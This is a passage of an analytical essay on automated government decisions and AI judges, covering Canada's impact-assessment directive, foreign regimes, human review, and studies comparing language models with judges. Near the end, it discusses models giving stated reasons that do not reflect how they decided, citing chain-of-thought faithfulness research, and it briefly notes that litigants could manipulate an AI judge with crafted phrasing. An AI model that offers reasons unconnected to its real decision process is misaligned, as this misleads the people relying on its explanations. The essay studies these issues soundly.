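| Highest approval needed | Department | Department | Deputy head, its top official | Treasury Board |

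Under the 2023 version, departments did not have to tell people about a Level I system. The draft requires a plain-language notice at every level, and at Levels III and IV the notice must also direct people to a published explanation of the system. Staff training becomes more demanding as the level rises.

At every impact level, departments must develop ways to test their data and model for bias before launch and to monitor the results afterwards. The draft would also require them to test for accuracy and to record complaints and cases in which staff overrode the system. The levels depend on how much harm a mistake would do, but neither version sets a maximum error rate or requires a comparison with the officials who previously did the work.

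### A work-permit tool, point by point

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published assessments of several of its tools, including two that process work permit applications from people already in Canada (*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, 2023). These two tools use rules written by staff and no machine learning. They pick out routine applications and record that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible, including on security grounds, and makes the final decision. Officers fully assess all other applications. The tools can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

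The department's answers added up like this:

| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Service would be slow or inefficient without the tools | 2 |
| The area attracts intense scrutiny or litigation (3), and the stakes are very high (4) | 7 |
| The decision concerns immigration | 1 |
| The tools partly automate the decision (2), involve judgement or discretion (4), do something staff would not otherwise do (2), and have users outside the team that built them (4) | 12 |
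| The effects are reversible (1), some last for months or longer (2), and all five types of impact are "little to no" (5) | 8 |
| Personal data, several data sources, links to other systems, and other answers about data | 22 |
| Total | 52 |

The department's 35 mitigation points earned no deduction, so the tools ended up at Level II. They would also be at Level II with 52 points out of the current maximum of 169, although the questions have changed since.

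Answers about data contributed almost three times as many points as answers about effects on people. If each of the seven answers about effects can score up to 4 points, the worst possible answers would have raised the total from 52 to 72, which is 43 per cent of the current maximum and still Level II. On the same assumption, the answer about reversibility could change the score by only 3 points, although the directive defines the levels partly by reversibility.

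The department rated the stakes "very high" but every type of impact "little to no", which looks odd. It explains that the tools only approve eligibility, so any harm from a refusal comes from an officer's decision. This is mostly convincing, but the tools also sort the remaining applications by complexity, and an officer might treat a complex file as suspicious. The department trains officers not to do this, and its manual says the categories don't indicate risk. The department also keeps the rules secret to protect the immigration system, so an applicant whose file the tools set aside can't find out why.

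The department checks the tools by monitoring whether officers would also have found the applicants eligible. It has a more exact check for a similar visitor visa tool. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says that the department sends officers a share of the applications the tool would approve, for full review. This produces evidence about cases that nobody would otherwise look at closely. If the department chose 300 such applications at random and officers agreed with the tool on all of them, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 1 per cent. The check can't show whether the officers were right, or whether the tool sends too many eligible people to the slower queue.

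### What it takes to reverse a decision

IRCC called the effects of a work-permit decision reversible because a refused applicant has 90 days to reapply and can go to the Federal Court. But an applicant who wins in court may still have lost the job, and a student who gets a visa in November has missed the start of the autumn term.

A decision also has to be contestable for anyone to reverse it. Let *H* be the harm from a wrongful refusal, *c* the chance that someone finds and corrects it, and *r* the share of the harm that a correction repairs. The average remaining harm is *H*(1 − *cr*). If a correction repairs 80 per cent of the harm and half of all wrongful refusals are corrected, 60 per cent of the harm remains. If only one in ten is corrected, 92 per cent remains. A department can estimate *r* by asking whether a decision is reversible, but *c* depends on notice, clear reasons and whether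 people have the time and confidence to object. Australia could legally cancel every Robodebt debt, but most people who received one never reached a tribunal.

Approvals can be hard to reverse too. Someone who wrongly receives a work permit may move house and turn down other offers before the department notices the mistake, and someone who wrongly receives a benefit may spend it and end up in debt. Automating only approvals protects people best if the agency agrees to bear the losses caused by its own mistakes.

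### Whether departments comply

For years the directive relied largely on departments to check themselves. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a presentation from that autumn, listed "increase and verify departmental compliance" as one aim of the revision. It proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary of how a system meets the requirements before it launches, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. It also proposed dropping the requirement to release source code, on the grounds that the government no longer required this for its other software.

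The peer reviews have been uneven. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* found that departments did not have to publish the reviews or complete them by a set time. The 2023 version of the directive fixed both problems. But the review attached to IRCC's visitor-visa tool dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive asks about. For a work-permit tool, the foreign ministry's data scientists reviewed documents that IRCC had supplied, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model*. Reading documents can expose a missing safeguard but is less likely to reveal wrong decisions. When Australia's Ombudsman checked Robodebt's written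 rules, for example, he judged them sound.

IRCC told parliament that it had published seven assessments by December 2023. The first four listed in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) are all at Level II, the highest level at which software may make the final decision. The department may have deliberately designed its tools to have modest effects, or the scoring may be lenient, and we can't tell which from the levels alone. Scores from different versions of the questionnaire are also hard to compare. An employment insurance tool with 27 points is at Level II in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, while a tool with 30 points is at Level I in another Government of Canada assessment.

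One of the department's most automated systems has no assessment. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists about ten tools that automate part of a decision, most of which only approve eligibility. Two can approve some applications outright. One handles emergency travel for Ukrainians and has an assessment. The other issues electronic travel authorisations, which many visitors need before they fly to Canada, and did not need an assessment because it predates the requirement.

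### Where other countries draw the line

In Germany and Finland, whether a decision can be automated depends on the kind of judgement it needs. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only where there is a legal basis for it and the authority has neither discretion nor latitude in assessing the facts. The authority must also consider relevant facts that an automatic process would miss. Tax and social benefits have separate rules, which allow full automation unless something about the case requires an official.

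Since May 2023, Finnish agencies have been able to automate a decision if it needs no case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already supplied that judgement. People must write the rules in advance, which excludes a model that learns its own criteria. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision must be able to ask a human to reconsider it free of charge.

Germany's tests give different results from Canada's. Canada would probably put a small discretionary grant for a street festival at Level I, but German law would not let software decide it alone. A deportation that followed automatically from a date in a file might involve no discretion, yet its effects could be permanent. Robodebt is a difficult case for a rule about discretion, because calculating a benefit from someone's income is mostly arithmetic. Germany's requirement of a legal basis would have been more useful, since ministers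 would have had to ask parliament to permit averaging.

The United Kingdom's rules depend on whether a human took part in the decision. The country used to ban significant decisions made solely by machine, with some exceptions. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely removes the ban, except for decisions that use especially sensitive personal data, such as health records. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection law has required safeguards instead. People must be able to get information about the decision, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, 2026).

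The safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if the machine's recommendation largely determined the outcome. An agency can avoid them by adding a reviewer, and it may overestimate in good faith how much the reviewer does. The UK's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*.

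The European Union's AI Act sets requirements according to how a system is used. It classes many systems used in public benefits, migration, policing and courts as high-risk. Developers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and make human oversight possible. Many public bodies must also assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

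In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, has set the rules for federal agencies' use of AI since April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system in a way that reflects how it will perform in real use, identify its expected benefits, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

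The rules differ most in what evidence an agency needs before launch:

| | What determines the rules | Proof of performance before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A score for risk and impact | Tests, but no pass mark |
| Germany | A legal basis and the absence of discretion | None in section 35a |
| Finland | No case-by-case judgement, and rules written by people | Quality checks, but no pass mark |
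| United Kingdom | Whether a human was meaningfully involved | None in Article 22C |
| European Union | A list of high-risk uses | Tests against thresholds the developer chooses |
| United States | Whether AI is a principal basis for an important decision | Tests that reflect real use, which officials can waive |

The American and European rules come closest to requiring a track record, but neither requires an agency to show that the system does better than the agency's officials. Australia's planned framework may add another approach.

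### How well human review works

Most of these rules depend at some point on a person who can correct the machine. Regulators say this person must do more than approve its output. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's public technology office and a law firm, calls for timely, meaningful and competent review. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that Dutch guidance asks reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), from the data protection regulator for EU institutions, recommends more formal and robust oversight for higher risks.

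Automation bias makes these standards hard to meet. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded to 97 per cent of the events they should have noticed. Students with an aid responded to only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. Most also followed the aid's recommendation when the gauges contradicted it.

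Studies of public decisions are less clear than those of students watching gauges. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. People may therefore defer to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. An agency that relies on its staff to catch a machine's mistakes would still have reason to worry.

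In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He concludes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives should then review that evidence before launch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* likewise warns that human oversight can fail to protect people and may even make things worse for them.

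An agency can test its reviewers by slipping files with wrong recommendations into their normal work and counting how many they correct. It also needs to count the correct recommendations they overturn. Suppose a system recommends refusing 1,000 claims and is wrong about 100 of them. If the reviewers correct 30 of those 100 but also approve 5 per cent of the 900 claims that should fail, they prevent 30 wrongful refusals and cause 45 wrongful payments, so total errors rise from 100 to 115. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the review is still worthwhile, because it prevents 120 units of harm and causes 45. If the two errors are equally bad, the agency would do better without it. Here too, someone has to make a value judgement, about how bad each error is, before the agency can use the test to decide whether review is worthwhile.

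Human review still has advantages. A reviewer may read a letter explaining that a bank deposit was a loan, when the software had only a record of the deposit. Most judges who overrode a bail algorithm did worse than it did, but a few did better, apparently because they had information it lacked. Reviewers can also catch mistakes that software repeats. If each reviewer independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a fault, the chance that nobody notices it in 50 cases is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. That chance is higher if the reviewers share the same training and blind spots. Noticing the fault helps only if the reviewer can report it to someone with the power to stop the system.

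### The official's duty to inquire

British public law may fill part of the gap that Article 22C leaves. Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, under a duty the courts established in the *Tameside* case in 1976. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage reasonably well without them. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

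On Huq's view, a benefits officer would need to know more than that a fraud model is usually accurate. If the officer relies heavily on the model, the authority may also need to know whether it has worked for claimants similar to the one being assessed, such as people with irregular earnings. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the model.

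The duty is weaker than it sounds because the authority decides, within wide limits, how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, since an official who depends on a system needs evidence of its reliability to make a rational decision. That may be right, but establishing it takes a lawsuit, and people can't challenge an official's use of AI if they don't know about it. Article 22C's right to information doesn't cover them, because a human was involved in the decision.

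### Who answers for the decision

A reviewer can also be there mainly so that someone is responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. Responsibility can also disappear altogether, as when the vendor blames the agency, the agency blames the software, and the official says the computer decided. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call an arrangement that allows this an "ethics sink" in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*.

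Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from how people choose to design AI software and the institution around it. Ethics sinks are therefore not inevitable, and the people who made those choices can answer for them. Schmitz and Bryson want a chain of responsible officials to link each decision to elected politicians, as German constitutional law requires. They add that this chain holds only because officials, unlike software, respond to penalties.

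Their framework has three conditions:

1. The agency keeps clear and fair lines of human accountability.
2. The people who work with an AI system are able to verify that it is functioning correctly.
3. The agency uses AI only where this does not weaken its ability to carry out the law legitimately or to look after the state's long-term interests.

The third condition concerns more than individual decisions. Officials have different moral outlooks, and some of them question instructions or report wrongdoing. Schmitz and Bryson worry that an agency that replaces many of them with AI would lose this resistance to extreme policies and the knowledge to do the work itself. The same differences in outlook produce the inconsistency between officials that makes automation attractive, so an agency can't remove all of the inconsistency without losing some of the resistance.

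Canada's directive meets the first condition fairly well because it makes a named senior official responsible for each system. The second is harder to meet. The directive requires training and a human decision at Levels III and IV, but a trained official may still be unable to tell when the system is wrong. A department could test this with the planted files described above and publish the results next to its impact score.

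## AI judges: competence where the right answer is disputed

Proving that an AI system can judge cases where the right answer is disputed requires a different kind of test from the ones that suit hurricane forecasts or benefit claims. Two competent judges can read the same contract or hear the same plea for a shorter sentence and disagree, and no later event will show which of them was right. An agency can plant a wrong recommendation among an official's files only if it already knows which recommendations are wrong, and in court the parties often disagree about which decision would be wrong.

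### Volokh's contest

The American legal scholar Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, works up to the AI judge through less ambitious jobs:

1. The system interprets for people in court who don't speak English. Human interpreters make mistakes too, so a court should switch once the software's mistakes are no more frequent and no more serious.
2. It writes briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit for one side.
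3. It drafts opinions for a judge. At first the judge tells it who should win. Later it writes the best opinion it can for each possible result, estimates which one is most persuasive, and proposes that result.
4. It decides. If judges almost never need to change its drafts, the court stops reviewing them.

Volokh compares the last step, from decision support to delegation, with a law firm making an associate a partner. The firm stops checking each piece of work and relies instead on one overall assessment of the person's judgment.

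Before each promotion, the system has to pass a contest that Volokh names after John Henry, who raced a steam drill in American folklore. The system and, say, ten human professionals do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing who produced them. The system passes if it does at least as well as the average human, because that is who it would replace. A candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges rather than the average trial judge.

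The panel judges a legal opinion by whether it persuades them. Volokh prefers this test to correctness because people disagree about what makes a decision correct, and sometimes think several answers are defensible. Each panel member can still say whether an opinion convinced them that its result is right. Lawyers often admire arguments they don't accept, but this contest counts only acceptance. A court that cares about compassion could also ask the panel about that.

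Questions of fact, such as whether a witness lied, do have right answers. To test these, Volokh would show the contestants recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps from evidence that emerged later, and count the correct findings.

Volokh would also require an AI judge to be secure against manipulation. Someone who altered a program that hears most of a state's cases could corrupt all of those cases, whereas a bribe corrupts only one judge. A program's rulings might also depend on some irrelevant phrase, which a rich litigant could find by trying thousands of versions of a brief. Publishing the program would let campaigners test it for racial bias, but would also make such phrases easier to find. Volokh suggests auditing the code and having several independently written programs vote, though he expects that people will find it hard to understand how a system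 that learns from data works.

Volokh also thinks the United States would have to amend its constitution first. In his view, the contest shows that a system is good enough to appoint, but the power to appoint it still comes from the public.

### What a persuaded panel proves

A panel's acceptance of an AI judge's opinion is better evidence that the opinion is correct when the system is a mediocre writer than when it is a brilliant one. Suppose two systems each decide 80 of 100 cases correctly, by whatever standard you accept. The first writes moderately well, and the panel accepts 80 per cent of its correct opinions and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. The second writes so well that the panel accepts 95 per cent of its correct opinions and 90 per cent of its wrong ones.

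| | Moderate writer | Brilliant writer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct opinions the panel accepts | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong opinions the panel accepts | 8 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 72 | 94 |
| Share of accepted opinions that are correct | 89% | 81% |

The second system wins the contest easily although it decides no better, and the panel's acceptance is almost no evidence that a particular opinion is right. Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates, and that we choose human judges by equally fallible means. That answer is reasonable for a system that argues about as well as a good lawyer, but less reassuring for one that argues better than anyone the panel has met. A court could reduce the problem by giving the panel the system's best opinion for each side, which Volokh's system writes anyway, and checking whether the panel agrees with the system's choice.

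Ten tasks are also too few. A system that makes no disgraceful decisions in ten cases could still make them in about a quarter of all cases, by the same calculation that limits what a short record of hurricanes can show.

Language models already do well in blind contests of this kind. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko and Salinas), sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions about contract law, answered them, and then compared anonymous answers by professors and models. The models won 75 per cent of 2,918 comparisons. The professors flagged 12 per cent of their colleagues' answers as harmful, compared with 3.5 per cent of the models'. These were short answers for students and did not decide anyone's case. Still, the results suggest that writing convincingly about law is no longer the main obstacle to Volokh's AI judge.

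### Three ways to show accuracy

In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) thinks a public worried about wrong decisions will want evidence of accuracy, and looks for ways to provide it.

One test of an AI judge's competence is consensus. Human baseball umpires miscall about 8 per cent of balls and strikes, and even people who dislike the radar-based "robot umpire" agree that it does better. But people also disagree about the rule. In the rule book, the strike zone is a three-dimensional space over home plate, and a pitch that clips any part of it is a strike. Umpires usually call such a pitch a ball if most of its path was outside, which is what players expect. A machine that follows the rule book therefore makes fewer mistakes by the book's standard but more by the one players expect, so somebody has to choose between them.

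Another measure is agreement with a higher court. Suppose an appeal court upholds 85 of 100 rulings by trial judges, and an AI system that reads the same files reaches the appeal court's result in 92. On Hasday's measure, the system is more accurate than the trial judges. The measure is practical because courts already have the records. But losing parties choose which cases to appeal, so the 100 cases aren't typical. Appeal courts also uphold many rulings that they wouldn't have made themselves, so the measure overstates the trial judges' accuracy. And a perfect score would show only that the system agrees with senior judges, who may be wrong.

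Hasday's remaining argument relies on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each of nine judges independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 90 per cent of the time. A system that could predict the majority vote of qualified judges would therefore be more accurate than a single judge. But if each judge has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right 27 per cent of the time. Judges who went to similar law schools and read the same precedents are likely to make the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, so it helps little when judges disagree about values.

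### Language models and human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. It had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, so only about eight judges saw each one. The judges responded to sympathy, which should have been legally irrelevant. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

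In a second experiment, judges and AI models decided which state's law governed a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. Some judges had to apply a firm rule and others a flexible standard. A passage from the study on Hacker News, a discussion site, adds that the judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law under the rule, though the difference could be due to chance. The model followed the law equally well under both.

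Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this formalism on a much larger scale. They compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In each scenario, a legal rule conflicted with a just result. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide, but still far more rigid than people.

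The models in these studies were also much more consistent than people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found the same when it asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable. On a question about the price of a permit, at least half of the models' answers were exactly 50. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's figure was higher than a person's in about 94 per cent of random pairs, so the models agreed with each other on something most people would reject.

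A model can be more consistent than human judges without being more accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with 123 retired judges who chose sentences in two fictional cases of rape and violence. It concludes that the models can be more accurate because their sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. But the average may not be the right sentence. Suppose half the judges choose 5 years and half choose 11, which averages 8, and a model always chooses 6. Every judge is 3 years from the average, and the model is only 2. If the right sentence is 8 years, the model is more accurate. If it is 10, the judges are off by 3 years on average and the model by 4.

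More recent models also do well on real cases. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on 128 of them. For each case, lawyers wrote up three judgments: the one the court had recorded, one that applied the statute while ignoring the circumstances, and one that relied on grounds without legal support. The study then checked which of the three was closest to each model's outcome.

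| Share of cases closest to | The court's judgment | The rigid judgment | The unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

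GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases, and in seven of them it was too rigid. So the best models can usually take circumstances into account when given the background and comparable precedents, as they were here. But the benchmark treats the court's decision as the right answer, so a model that copied a harsh court's prejudices would score well. Some of these cases may also have been in the models' training data, since the recordings were public.

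Older results were much worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Human examiners marked the models' facts 72 per cent correct, but their legal reasoning less than 40 per cent. When another language model graded the same answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. This is a reason for courts to keep people on Volokh's panel.

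Models have biases too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that a person's prestige influenced models less than it influences people, but that models were more inclined than people to think well of someone merely for being a victim.

### Whether following the rules is a success

Posner thinks the judges' departures from the rules may be a strength, because rules sometimes produce bad results that nobody intended. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, quotes with some amusement another argument from Posner's paper with Saran, that GPT-4o decided like the students and so must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. This assumes that the professionals were right. In the war crimes case, their decisions on a question of law depended partly on how likable the defendant was, and a less likable defendant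 could fairly complain.

Whether strict rule-following is a mistake depends on whether the law gives the judge a choice. Suppose a tenant has 14 days to contest an eviction and files on day 15 because she was in hospital. If the statute allows late filing for "good cause", a judge who refuses to consider the hospital stay is misapplying it. If the statute says 14 days without exception, a judge who accepts the late filing is overruling the legislature, though perhaps with good reason. A system that always refuses late filings makes a legal mistake only in the first case. A useful test would therefore report the two kinds of case separately, which most of these experiments don't do.

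Katz and Zamir's results raise a further problem. If a model ignores justice when told to follow the law and ignores the law when told to do justice, whoever writes its instructions makes a value choice for every case it decides. Choosing the model is also a value choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes asking five models whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Balkinization's *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024) argues on similar grounds that AI never removes value judgments from legal interpretation but only moves them to another stage. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* makes the same complaint about judges who ask a model what an ordinary word means. *Prompting from the bench*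 (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) strengthens that complaint by finding that models' answers to such questions correlate at best moderately with people's.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber welcomes rigidity. He imagines a new country where human legislators write the laws and a model called Judge.AI applies them. Any citizen can describe a plan to Judge.AI and learn whether it is legal, and the answer binds the court if the government later prosecutes. Kieffaber argues that anyone who believes judges should apply only the text of a law has to call this a utopia, because predictability is the point of that belief. He thinks people who object that the results might be unjust are making a moral argument that they should take to the legislature.

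The advance answer would be a benefit. A welfare recipient who could have asked in 2016 whether averaged income proves a debt, and received a binding no, would have been spared much hardship. Leaving the value choices to the legislature also resembles a government setting an inflation target for a central bank to pursue. But legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "good cause" because they cannot foresee every case, and judges must make value choices to apply them. Kieffaber tells readers to assume that Judge.AI works, and so does not address this difficulty.

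Uniform decisions can do harm as well as good, even where the law is clear. Disagreement among human judges gives losing parties a reason to appeal and higher courts a reason to step in. About a fifth of the Australian tribunal decisions that examined income averaging under Robodebt accepted it. A single AI system in the tribunal's place might have rejected averaging every time and ended the scheme early, or it might have accepted it every time and made the scheme look lawful.

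Human judges can be indefensibly inconsistent, though. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of winning with one immigration judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building. Some other evidence against judges is weaker. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session.

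### How fair a machine hearing seems

Losing parties are more likely to obey a court if they think it treated them fairly. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia had participants read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rate how fair the proceedings were. The proceedings varied in whether they included a hearing and whether the parties could understand the decision.

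Participants rated the human judge as fairer, but a hearing and an understandable decision each reduced the gap. An AI judge that offered both scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. The gap came more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it couldn't understand the litigant, so a good track record might reduce it further. But participants were reading about strangers' cases, and someone who has just lost custody of a child may feel differently. The ratings also measure acceptance, which Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish from a right to decide.

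### Private arbitration and Estonia's missing robot judge

Volokh expected AI judging to start in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At launch, the system handled only construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and both sides had to agree to use it. It analyses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final award. Feiner writes in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that such a system is attractive because, although it would make mistakes as judges do, it wouldn't have more cases than it had time to handle.

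Because a human issues the award, this is still decision support, at least on paper. A start-up called Arbitrus goes further. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) write that their product already does as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from US$100,000 to US$10,000. Kieffaber, who sells the product, also wrote the Judge.AI argument, so he has a financial interest in its conclusion.

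Arbitration is a safer place to try AI than a criminal court, since nobody goes to prison and the parties have consented. But it may be a poor source of public evidence, because most awards are confidential and American courts very rarely overturn one for a legal mistake, so errors could go unnoticed for years. Even a system that works well for two construction companies with lawyers could serve a tenant facing eviction badly.

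Estonia never built the robot judge it is famous for. In 2019 *Wired* reported that the justice ministry wanted an AI system to decide small claims of up to €7,000, but in 2022 the ministry said it had no such project. It was looking at automating steps in court procedure, including the fast procedure for payment orders, in which a creditor applies online and the court sends the debtor an order to pay. If the debtor objects, the fast procedure ends, and a disputed claim needs an ordinary court case. Software can do much of the work in the fast procedure because it never has to decide who is right. The danger, as with Robodebt, is that people who never saw the letter are treated as if they had agreed.

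Judges use AI more than these formal schemes suggest. The University of Chicago account mentions surveys in which a majority of federal judges report using it in some way. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, wrote in 2024 that he had asked a chatbot whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The chatbot's answer didn't affect the outcome of the case.

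### Reasons that people can follow

Several philosophers and lawyers would object to putting an AI system in charge even if it decided as well as good judges do, by any measure its critics chose.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapts Estlund's objection to rule by experts, arguing that coercive public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand the grounds for them. Algorithms may reach better results by methods that nobody can follow, and a public that relies on them then loses its say in those decisions. Danaher considers two responses. People could refuse to use such systems, but they would give up the better results. They could also find ways to keep up with the systems, but Danaher doubts this will work well enough.

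In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that requiring an AI system to explain its inner workings holds software to a double standard. We ask a judge for reasons in ordinary terms, such as what she took the facts to be and why they mattered, rather than an account of her brain. By the same standard, an AI system that gives such reasons should satisfy us. The argument is stronger now than in 2019 because language models can write a full opinion for every case, whereas busy judges often rule in a single line. If the opinion gets a date wrong, the losing party can appeal on that ground, regardless of how the system produced the error.

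The reply works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. Posner doubts that they are, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, bases an argument against AI judges of any quality on this point. He imagines a monster that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain characters tend to follow certain others. That explains how the ruling came about but gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that every AI system of the current kind is in the same position because it decides by correlation, so even an excellent opinion from it is a justification added after the decision.

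Volokh had already conceded that an AI judge's opinion might not accurately describe how it reached its result. He thinks human judges are similar, since they often react first and explain later. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that we know this about machines but can only suspect it of human judges. He adds that conscious human reasoning works with reasons, even though the brain cells it depends on do not.

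This answer assumes much of what is in dispute. If reasoning can emerge from brain cells, it might also emerge from a network that learned by correlation, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi even allows that such a network could be conscious. Experiments can partly answer whether a model's stated reasons drive its decisions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, tested this by cutting short a model's written reasoning or inserting mistakes into it, and seeing whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely by task, and on most tasks larger models relied on it less. A court could run a similar test by removing the fact on which an opinion relies and asking the system for a new decision. This can't be done with a human judge, who would remember the first case. If the system keeps reaching the same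 result and giving a new reason for it, its stated reasons don't drive its decisions.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi is more convincing about cases that have no single right answer. If either result would be defensible, a court can tell the losing party that someone weighed the reasons on both sides, in a process better than the alternatives, but it can't tell her that the correct answer went against her. Posner seems to mean the same thing when he says of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

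### A right to a human decision

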